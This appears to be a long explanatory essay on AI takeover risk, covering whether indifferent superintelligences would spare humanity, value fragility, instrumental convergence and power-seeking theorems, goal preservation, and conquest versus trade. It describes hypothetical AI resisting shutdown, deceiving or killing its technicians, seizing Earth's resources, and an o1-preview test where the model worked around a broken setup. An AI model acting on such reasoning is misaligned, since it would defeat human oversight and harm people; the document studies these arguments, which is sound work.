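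People who say such agents would give other minds "zero weight" may mean that the average weight across many agents is zero, that one agent's weight is exactly zero (as with the paperclip maximiser), or that the weight is positive but too small to change what the agent does. An agent of this last kind would prefer a world with people in it, all else being equal, but would still take the planet apart to make a few more paperclips.

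### Weights and costs

How small is too small depends on what it costs to leave other minds alone. Suppose an agent controls the solar system and could spare humanity by giving up a share c of its resources. Let P be the share it spends on its own projects, and let S be 1 if it spares humanity and 0 if it doesn't. With the utility function U = (1 − w) · P + w · S, sparing humanity is worth (1 − w)(1 − c) + w, and not sparing it is worth 1 − w. The agent therefore spares humanity when

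w > (1 − w) · c,

which for very small weights is almost the same as w > c.

One candidate for c is Earth's share of the Sun's light, which MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts at about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.) For illustration, suppose also that weights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Nobody has measured such a distribution, and the standard deviations in the table are invented.

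| Standard deviation of w | Agents that spare Earth (w > c) | Agents equally hostile (w < −c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | about 3 in a million | about 3 in a million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 33% | about 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 48% | about 48% |

The average weight is zero in every row. The share of agents that spare Earth depends on how wide the spread is compared with what agents would lose by sparing it. The spread is ten times wider in the second row than in the first, which makes sparing Earth about 100,000 times more common. The share also depends on the shape of the distribution. If 95 per cent of agents had goals that did not include other minds, and the other 5 per cent followed the second row, the share that spared Earth would fall from 33 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

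The last column covers agents with w below −c, which would give up as much as Earth's sunlight to stop people getting what they want. In the comments under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one reader objects to writers who say that AIs might care about people a little but don't also mention outcomes worse than death. If weights are symmetrical, the reader has a point, because a wider spread produces more hostile agents as well as more kind ones.

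A small shift in the average value that agents place on other minds would greatly change the outcome. With an average of 1 in a billion and a standard deviation of 1 in 10 billion, almost every agent would spare Earth and almost none would be hostile. So any reason to think that the process that makes minds tends to make them slightly kind could outweigh the argument from the size of value space.

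How much an agent would have to give up to spare humans is also uncertain. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and treats that mass as raw material for computers. An agent that wanted to take the Sun apart would give up much more than the sunlight that reaches Earth if it left the Sun burning for Earth's sake. But MIRI notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for eight billion people. That is around 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, some 200,000 times less than the light that reaches Earth. An agent that gave other minds far too little weight to save the planet might still keep people alive in some form that used fewer resources, though perhaps not one they would choose.

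### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky wrote the essay on sunlight in 2024 to answer the popular claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big that they will have no use for it. He imagines a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all of its light. Leaving a hole for Earth would give up the same share of that light as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich; he would have to want to. Likewise, a hole in the shell leaves the agent with slightly less for everything else it wants, so it needs a reason to make one.

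The essay also offers some support for step 4. Even if Arnault handed out $77 at random until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion things. Far more things than that cost $77, so the chance that he would pay for any particular one is very small.

The sunlight argument depends on the agent always having a use for more energy. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would leave Earth its sunlight even if it didn't care about anyone there. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that superintelligences will be so easily satisfied. A company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might build an energetic successor to do its work. And if training produces a tangle of a hundred desires, at least one probably covers enough of the world that a little more energy always helps. This is because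 limiting a desire in space, time and effort takes extra machinery.

The point about a hundred desires is the most persuasive, since a single unlimited desire is enough. But it assumes that training favours goals that need less machinery, which may not be true. Yudkowsky's evidence from an existing system is weaker. In a security test, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and read out the answer. This shows that the model persisted at an assigned task, which a system could do without wanting unlimited energy.

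The best reply is that almost nobody disputes what the essay proves, which is that superintelligences that don't care about people at all won't leave a hole in the shell for sunlight. They might care slightly. Arnault is an awkward example, because one commenter puts his charitable giving at about $100 million, more than a million times the share of his wealth at issue. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he meant only to refute the argument from size, and that whether an AI would care is a separate question. That is a fair reading, but it means the essay can't be used as evidence that w is too small.

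Other commenters object to the comparison with a random gift. They argue that people would be asking to keep something they already have, and that an AI that takes over the solar system has to decide what happens to them because they already exist. It need never consider most of the things that $77 could buy. One commenter replies as an imagined future AI, GPT-100, that thousands of earlier AIs have at least as good a claim on its charity, and that humans didn't set Africa aside for the remaining wild primates. Another argues that an AI could care a little about people but not enough to save them. Once an economy is taking Earth apart, air and food become expensive, and an AI willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival won't pay for a place in an artificial habitat.

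The existence of people weakens step 4. That step counts everything a goal could be about, while the minds an agent actually meets are far fewer, and an agent with some general concern for existing minds wouldn't have to single out humans by chance. But people's existence only brings them to the agent's attention and doesn't make the agent care about them.

### Drawing a goal at random

A deeper problem with step 1 is that "a random draw" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to make the draw. Suppose someone picks a random square with sides of up to two metres. The chance that its sides are shorter than one metre is a half if every length is equally likely, but a quarter if every area is equally likely. Neither method is more random than the other. Goals are much harder to list than squares, and the chance of drawing one that spares other minds can vary far more depending on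 the method.

One method is to list every possible state of the world and give each an independent random score, as likely to be negative as positive. Research on power-seeking uses similar random rewards. Step 2 then holds exactly, because reversing all the scores gives an equally likely goal. The agent's favourite state is equally likely to be any state on the list, so the chance that it contains living people is the share of listed states that do. If the states are arrangements of atoms, that share is tiny, since almost all arrangements contain nothing alive. But if the list has only three entries, "people flourish", "people live on a reserve" and "people are gone", the chance is two in three. The short list looks contrived, but the long one also depends on a choice of what to list, and developers don't train AIs by scoring arrangements of atoms one at a time.

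A second method uses a simplicity prior, which makes goals with shorter programs more likely. Step 2 is still roughly true under this method, because "help other minds" and "hinder other minds" differ by little more than a minus sign. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

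*The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* shows how much the choice of universal machine matters. A similar construction modifies any universal machine so that it outputs a chosen goal g unless the program begins with ten 1s, in which case it runs the rest of the program as before. The modified machine can still compute everything the original could, but if coin flips decide each bit of the program, it outputs g with a probability of at least 1,023 in 1,024. Requiring twenty 1s raises the probability to more than 999,999 in a million. Since g could be paperclips or concern for weaker minds, a preference for simplicity puts no limit on the probability of either unless the machine is specified.

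*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) points out that computable approximations to the simplicity prior don't always come to agree if they start from different machines. Anyone who uses the prior has to rely on an approximation, because the full prior is impossible to compute. This weakens the usual defence of simplicity priors, which is that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough evidence. The defence is weaker still for the goals of superintelligences, because nobody has observed any. Simplicity may also be the wrong thing to favour. A commenter on the simplicity post suggests that goals learned from a huge body of data could be about as complicated as the data.

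A third method draws goals from human concepts, on the assumption that an AI trained on human writing will want things that people have words for. In a toy model, human moral concepts can express a million values, and one of them is a wish for weaker minds to get what they want. An AI picks k of the million at random and weights them equally. It has a k in a million chance of picking the wish, and the wish gets a weight of 1/k if picked, so the average weight over many AIs is one in a million for any k. That is more than 2,000 times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

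This average is misleading. If each AI has 1,000 values, only one AI in 1,000 gives weaker minds any weight, and it gives them a thousandth, far more than sparing Earth requires. If each has 100,000 values, one AI in ten spares Earth. In this model, then, other minds benefit most when AIs have many values, and a high average isn't enough. Adding a wish to frustrate weaker minds to the million values would bring the average back to zero. Whether such wishes are as common as kind ones is a question about human culture, and it can't be settled by the symmetry of abstract possibilities.

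Anyone who calls an unaligned goal random therefore has to say what process produces it. For AI that process is training, which does not closely resemble any of these methods, though the third starts with the material that developers use.

### Near misses

Developers aim for goals close to what people want, so a critic of the random-draw argument could say that most AIs will end up with roughly the right values. Value fragility is the claim that an agent that optimises hard for slightly wrong values will produce a world with almost nothing of worth in it. If that is true, slightly wrong values would be about as bad as randomly drawn ones.

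Yudkowsky introduced the idea by asking what would happen if human values lost a single part. Carlsmith goes through Yudkowsky's examples in *An even deeper atheism*. Without boredom, the future could be one excellent experience repeated for ever. Without concern for contact with reality, people could spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, there could be apparent flourishing that nobody experienced. Carlsmith also reports the researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are all rather specific ways of being slightly different; deleting a whole part of a value system is not a typical small error.

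The more general argument relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree well over the situations people normally meet but may disagree over the much larger range of possibilities that a superintelligence searches. If they do, the outcome it ranks highest would be no better by human standards than one chosen at random, and most people place very little value on a random arrangement of matter.

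Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove several results about AIs whose values are close to human values but don't match them exactly. In their model, training guarantees that the AI's values are close in some specified sense, and the AI then optimises with ever greater power. They call the AI's values catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as that power grows, whatever the starting conditions and optimisation method.

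Their simplest example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1. One of their optimisers multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the AI's rating and k its power, then rescales the results to add up to one. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.5 when k is zero, and a weak optimiser lowers it only slightly. At k = 10 the crash has a probability of about 70 per cent and the expected value is 0.26. At k = 50 the crash is more than 99 per cent likely.

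If a world has finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a single wrong rating can make an AI catastrophic. A world of 20 on-off switches has more than a million states, and training would have to get the rating of every one right. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic AI has to rate all of those and at least one other differently from people, so people are safer the more states they consider perfect.

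The result is worse for a continuous world, where catastrophic values can pass the test however rarely they differ from human values by more than a small tolerance. The proof takes the human value function and adds a very narrow spike at the worst possible state. Random sampling will almost never hit the spike, but an agent that searches for the highest-valued state will find it.

The last result concerns an AI that cares about everything people care about but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant AI might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. An outcome is efficient if the AI can't improve one without making the other worse. Any efficient outcome, including the one with the most meals and completely dissatisfied customers, is the AI's favourite under some weighting of the two. The worst outcome such an AI could choose is therefore the efficient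 one that people like least. This is often bad, but it is the worst possible outcome only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

These theorems all concern what could pass a test, and Cross and colleagues note that they don't show how likely that is. They describe the spike as unnatural and expect most natural near misses to be well aligned if the test is strict. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would need a distribution over the values that training might produce, which brings back the problem of drawing goals at random. The simplicity post came out of their attempt to choose such a distribution.

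*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, mentions a stronger test that would exclude the worst cases by requiring the AI's values to be close to human values in every state, not just in most of them. If the two never differ by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's favourite state can't be more than 0.02 worse than people's own favourite. Nobody can check every state, so the researchers suggest limiting how hard an AI optimises, for example by building quantilizers, which choose among the better actions instead of always taking the best.

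Carlsmith also doubts value fragility because the argument seems to prove too much, since people's values differ slightly too. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of repeated bliss, or with life in experience machines, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy nearly everything of value. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as worthless. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a person should trust nobody else with the future, nor even their own later self after a moving book has changed them a little.

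Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks that many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser if they had a superintelligence's power. He calls the claim that humans would come to agree after enough reflection a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. He asks why reflection would bring humans together but not an AI that had learned to be nice in ordinary situations. The general argument, as he presents it, also doesn't explain when and why two similar sets of values stop agreeing, so for now it is hard to tell which small differences in values are harmless.

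He also suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent ruling everything. People with different values live together partly because none of them can remake the world alone. He doesn't find this very reassuring about AI, since a balance of power among agents that want staples, thumbtacks and paperclips would protect people only if someone on their side had enough power to affect the outcome.

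Not all values are fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip can have it in a universe arranged almost entirely to suit someone else. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be satisfied with a universe of paperclips if nothing in it suffered. An agent that lacks most human values but gives what people want a weight above c would leave them their planet. The people on Earth would be alive, but by Yudkowsky's standard almost all the value of the future would still be lost, because the other stars would go to something worthless.

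## Instrumental convergence and its limits

If an agent gave other minds no weight, how it treated them would depend on the means it used to reach its goals. Those means may be easier to predict than the final goals themselves. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win yacht races could both use ten million dollars. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals. If this is true, people can predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing what it wants.

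### The list of convergent means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that even an AI with a harmless goal will behave harmfully unless its designers take great care. Later writers built on this argument. He explains the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess games.

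A chess-playing robot can't win games while its power is off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. A better algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. More computers and energy would let it search more moves, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from. If its goal changed, it would stop trying to win, so it has a reason to protect that goal. Omohundro compares this to an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who could talk it into burning them. Each step applies equally to an agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

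Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading, since nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet most people do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He defines a means as convergent if having it would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means, and he lists five.

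| Means | Why it serves most goals | When the reason is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | The goal is nearly complete, or a copy can take over |
| Goal preservation | A future self with the same goal will keep pursuing it | Other agents reward or punish the agent for having particular goals |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better plans | Good advice is available, or thinking costs more than it gains |
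| Better technology | The same materials produce more of what the agent wants | Development is expensive, or rivals could misuse the result |
| Resources | Matter, energy, space and time are useful for almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or the agent can't yet use them cheaply |

Instrumental convergence has important exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, so Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival for software. Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses, either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

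Self-improvement can also conflict with goal preservation. Omohundro notes that a modification that subtly changed the robot's goal could spoil its whole future by its present standards, so he expects it to study itself carefully before changing anything. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than most models of AI risk assume. An agent that couldn't verify what an improved successor would want would face much the same problem as its human makers, and it might prefer to run its existing program on more computers. How far this restrains a superintelligence depends on whether it could solve the alignment problem for itself.

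Bostrom's argument about resources is meant to cover even modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using more resources to check its count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use other planets' matter for defences and for computers to plan with. Self-replicating space probes would let it do this with few of its own resources, since it would need to build only one probe, which would build the rest. But the argument about checking assumes that the agent gives up nothing it values by continuing. If the agent had even a slight preference for leaving things alone, the benefit of another check would eventually be too small to outweigh it.

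Bostrom makes his strongest claim about resources only for a singleton, which has no rivals. He says strategic considerations could significantly qualify his list of instrumental goals for agents that face others of similar power, in ways nobody fully understands.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom presented these arguments informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of them for Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines where it goes next, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

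Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door to a hall with three rooms. Neither door lets the agent back into the corridor, so it will end up in one room and stay there. The rewards in the corridor and the hall make no difference because the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run.

If the reward for each room is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four rooms has the same chance of being the best. Three of them are behind the right-hand door, so an optimal agent goes right with a probability of 3/4. With n rooms on the right, the probability would be n/(n + 1), or 99.9 per cent for 999 rooms. The agent goes right because its favourite room is more likely to be there, not because it wants options for their own sake.

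The theorem covers every way of rearranging a given reward function's rewards among the states, so it doesn't require independent random rewards. If the four rooms have rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 arrangements, and the 8 is behind the right door in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense.

The general result compares two sets of possible long-run outcomes, where an outcome specifies how much time the agent ends up spending in each state. Call the sets D and D′. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns D′ into part of D. Suppose also that the outcomes in D and D′ share no states with any other outcome that could be uniquely best. Let P_φ(D) be the probability that some outcome in D is best after a rearrangement φ of the rewards. Then, whatever reward function or distribution of reward functions one starts with,

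number of φ with P_φ(D) > P_φ(D′) ≥ number of φ with P_φ(D) < P_φ(D′).

If D contains an extra outcome that could be uniquely best, the reverse inequality fails for some reward functions. In the corridor, D′ is the room on the left and D is the three rooms on the right.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average reward an agent could obtain from there if it might have any of a range of goals:

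POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest total reward an agent can get from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. E is the average over reward functions. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the room on the left has a power of 1/2 and the hall on the right has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three draws.

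The theorem applies to shutdown if the model represents it as a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, a wrong turn can lead into a ghost and end the game, while the other directions keep thousands of later end states within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's scoring system.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that an action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment, an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal with a probability of 1/3, while the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with a probability of 2/3. Similarly, suppose a driver can take a roundabout that gives access to three shops or a side road that leads more directly to two of them. The roundabout offers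 more options, but two times in three the driver's favourite shop is on the side road, and the roundabout would be a detour.

The proof covers only optimal agents in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to agents that are imperfect or can see only part of their surroundings, but they haven't proved this. Counting arrangements equally is also a choice about how to weight goals. A developer who wants the agent in the left room will try to put the highest reward there, so the other 18 arrangements matter only if the attempt fails. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

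The theorem also doesn't cover other agents. An agent can walk into a hall with three rooms without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say nobody yet has a formal account of when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from others.

### A region the agent doesn't care about

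In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) address more directly what happens to others. They model a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources, and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

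Let u be the best total the agent could reach in all the other regions without extra resources. If some plan in the indifferent region gives back everything it borrows and also yields resources that would allow a total above u elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If Δ is the difference in value between its favourite and least favourite states of the region, it will still take resources whenever they allow a total above u + Δ. For example, suppose the agent could reach 100 without the region's resources and 103 with them. It takes them if Δ is 0 or 2, but if Δ is 5 the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. This is the same kind of comparison as that between w, the weight an agent gives to other minds, and c, what it loses by sparing them.

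These theorems show only that the agent takes something, and one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy them. The bleaker conclusion comes from a toy world that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, permanently destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a cell's value. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives some regions more weight than others.

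Suppose the agent's home region is 0000 and a neighbouring region is 0110, which is how its residents like it. If the agent is indifferent to the neighbouring region, or gives it a tenth of the weight of its own, it burns all four of the residents' cells and turns its home region into 1111. If it gives the residents' region twice the weight of its own, it burns three of its home cells and turns the residents' region into 1111. The residents lose what they wanted in every case, because the agent cares about the number of 1s in their region and not about what they want.

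The model allows a utility function that rewards the agent for leaving the region as its residents prefer, and such a function would protect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that an agent won't have this goal by default, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. The model therefore shows what residents could expect from an agent that didn't care about them, but it doesn't estimate how often agents would care.

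What happens to minds living in such a region depends mainly on whether the agent would gain more than it lost by taking the region's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land on Earth receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things, equal to about ten days of sunlight. As in the sunlight argument, plentiful energy elsewhere wouldn't stop an indifferent agent from taking Earth's resources, but a large enough loss would. Resistance could increase the agent's losses, and trading with the residents might yield more than taking from them, as long as they could offer something the agent couldn't seize.

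The agent in this model knows the result of every action and is not part of the world it changes. Extra resources never leave it worse off, and the model includes other agents only as part of how a region behaves. A real agent might not find the plan that the theorem describes, or might judge it too risky to try.

### Having a means and pursuing it

In his definition, Bostrom infers what agents will probably pursue from what would be useful for them to have. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says he thinks this step is invalid. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. It argues that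 predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AIs would want power so much that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Nate Sharadin objects to another part of the definition, the idea of promoting a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he argues that anyone who makes Bostrom's argument must explain what this means. He considers the view that a means promotes a goal by making success more probable and the view that it does so by fitting the goal in some way. He finds neither adequate to support Bostrom's conclusion about the danger of superintelligence.

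Some defenders reply that a superintelligence would have to sacrifice much less than a person to get resources and technology. Gallow answers that giving something up is a sacrifice only if the agent would rather not do it, so calling the sacrifice small already assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right for some goals. If an agent wants only to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time it spends gathering resources is a loss. But for an agent whose goal extends over centuries, an hour spent acquiring a factory is a small sacrifice, whatever the goal is. So the defenders' reply depends more on how far ahead the agent's goals reach than on what they are about.

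In his own test, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random. He spreads probability over all the utility functions it could have and asks which option a perfectly rational agent would choose. An option is convergent in a weak sense if the agent's chance of choosing it from n options is greater than 1/n. He first proves that whenever two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. This is compatible with Bostrom's claim, which is only about what is likely.

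He then finds that the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no similar bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, and thinks nobody should give better than even odds that the agent will promote them. He thinks the biases he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

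Random desires can produce a bias against chance. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin flip between C and D, and that the values it places on all four are drawn independently from the same bell curve. The coin flip is worth the average of C and D, and an average of two draws is less often extreme than a single draw, so the coin flip is the best option about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent each for A and B.

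The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes fits the corridor example, where the right door leads to more choices, but he disagrees about what follows for survival. Suppose an agent with random desires has four plans, each with a different result, and three of them would wear out its hardware. It will choose a plan that destroys it three times in four. In Pac-Man, survival and options go together because death ends the game. They would often go together in real life too, since a destroyed agent can't choose anything, but how often depends on the situations AIs will actually face.

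Clark (2026) replies in *The Veto Variable* that we can tell which way an incentive points without a distribution over goals, because being shut down too early harms any goal that needs the agent to keep running. Clark concedes that this alone doesn't predict what the agent will do.

### Power as a predictor

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the argument. He notes that the earlier theorems are limited to particular kinds of goals, usually the sum of separate rewards over time, and particular kinds of environments, such as a universe divided into regions. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. The agent can rank these outcomes in any way, as long as it maximises expected utility.

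Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by a random utility function that favours no outcome over another and rules out no range of values. A means is convergent if an agent with such a utility function is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. He gives three precise versions of this definition, some more demanding than others, and several definitions of power. He concludes that power is a convergent means on each of his definitions, though to different degrees.

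He also proves that neither power nor any other convergent means can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, suppose an agent could take control of either a shipping company or a television network. Each would let it do things the other wouldn't, and which one would give it more power may depend on what it wants. In cases like this, knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict the choice.

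An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If it could bring about any outcome, its favourite would be among them, so no other option could be better for it, leaving aside what it would have to give up to get that power. Suppose instead that one option lets it choose among 999 outcomes and the alternative leads to the only remaining one. With no information about its goals, the odds are 999 to 1 that it prefers the larger set, as in the corridor example but with more rooms. The argument is therefore least informative about ordinary choices between modest advantages and most informative about an agent that could become a singleton.

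Tarsney defends only this premise. He is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, because he isn't convinced that eliminating dangerous tendencies from AIs will be hard. He also doubts the common argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility. If advanced AIs don't behave that way, his results may not apply to them.

### Whether an agent must keep its goal

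Gallow supports Bostrom on goal preservation, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, the ability to choose suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep its ends. They call their argument the timing problem: giving up a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take the means to a goal it has. The agent is still pursuing the goal before the change, and it can't be at fault afterwards for not pursuing a goal it no longer has.

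One reply is that the agent decides whether to accept the change while it still has the old goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser will run for ten days and can make 100 paperclips a day. At the end of the first day, its owners offer an update that would make it want staples instead, which it could make at 300 a day. If it wants as many paperclips as possible over the ten days, refusing gives it 1,000 and accepting gives it 100. Accepting is a bad choice for the same reason that smashing its own machines would be.

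This reply assumes that the agent's present goal covers the whole ten days. A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* makes the assumption explicit with a formula. If V₀ is what the agent values now and s_t is the state of the world on day t, such an agent maximises the expected value of

Σ V₀(s_t), summed over all future days.

An agent could instead judge each day by the values it will have on that day (V_t rather than V₀). If each paperclip or staple is worth one point to an agent that wants it, this agent gets 1,000 points by refusing the update and 2,800 by accepting it, so it accepts. Neither agent makes a mistake in choosing means to its ends.

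Southan and colleagues are therefore right that instrumental rationality alone doesn't guarantee goal preservation. An agent also needs a goal that makes it care about the future by its present standards. The commenter thinks developers will probably build such agents, because humans are roughly like that, current AIs seem to be a little like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't. Gallow's result doesn't conflict with this, because the desires in his model are about whole worlds, including their futures, and so already apply to what happens after a change of goal.

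People also resist some goal changes because they think the new goal would be wrong. Southan, replying to comments on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepts that an agent with moral beliefs might have this reason to resist. But instrumental convergence doesn't assume there are moral facts, so its defenders can't use them to support goal preservation.

### Tools, obstacles and raw material

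These critics dispute how often an indifferent agent would seek power, how much it would give up to get it, and whether it would keep its goal. None of them argues that such an agent would protect other minds once they stopped being useful. An agent that does pursue the means on Bostrom's list has reasons to treat other optimisation processes as tools, obstacles or raw material, depending on the circumstances.

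The same people could be useful, an obstacle and a source of raw materials at different times. An AI might depend on a team of technicians to keep its data centre running, which would give it a reason to keep them healthy and perhaps contented. If they considered switching it off, they would become an obstacle, which it could remove by persuading, deceiving, paying or killing them. Instrumental convergence alone doesn't determine which of these is best. If robots later took over the maintenance and nobody could switch the AI off, the technicians would be neither useful as workers nor a threat, but their bodies and the land they live on would still contain matter and energy. Bostrom writes in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

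Other optimisation processes are more likely than ordinary objects to get in an agent's way. A rock on a building site stays where it is, but a rival firm or another AI may compete for the site, even if its final goal is completely different. Firms and AIs are also more useful than rocks because they can solve problems, repair machines and keep agreements. Biological evolution could cause problems too, for example if bacteria in the agent's cooling pipes kept adapting to its disinfectants. Convergent instrumental goals give the agent reasons to work with these processes, avoid them, weaken them or take them apart.

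These reasons don't make the agent value any of them for their own sake, so they leave w unchanged. They don't make it spiteful either, and an agent that gains nothing by harming someone has no instrumental reason to harm them. An agent with a large positive w would also have reasons to seek resources, since it could use them to help others. A well-intentioned goal can still be dangerous if it leaves something out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of a system with the goal of curing cancer, which might kidnap people to experiment on or cover the Earth with robotic laboratories.

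Good treatment that rests only on usefulness can also end suddenly. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which cooperates with people because that is the best way to do it. If it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would turn on people at once, even though its goal had not changed. How long such a machine would keep cooperating depends on what people could still offer it and what it would risk by attacking them.

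## Other agents as trading partners

An agent that does not value other minds may still treat them well if it gains more by trading with them than by taking what they have. This depends mostly on how strong those minds are and whether the two sides can trust each other, though some writers also consider minds the agent will never meet.

### Conquest and trade compared

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose two agents both want a stock of resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the stronger agent wins with probability p, the fight destroys a share d of the stock, and the winner takes the rest. Conquest is then worth

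p · (1 − d)

to the stronger agent, while a deal is worth whatever share it gets under the deal.

If the agents are equals and a fight would destroy 20 per cent of the stock, each expects 0.40 from fighting and would get 0.50 from an even split. Both prefer the split, even if neither cares what happens to the other. But if one agent has a 99.99 per cent chance of winning and the fight would destroy only 0.01 per cent, conquest is worth about 0.9998 to that agent, so it will accept only a deal that gives it more than that.

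| Stronger side's chance of winning | Share destroyed | Value of conquest to the stronger side | Weaker side's share in deals that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.855 | 0.095 to 0.145 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.0001 to 0.0002 |

The range in the last column is always as wide as the share that a fight would destroy. So if a fight would destroy anything, some deal is better for both sides than fighting, but a very weak party can't expect much from it.

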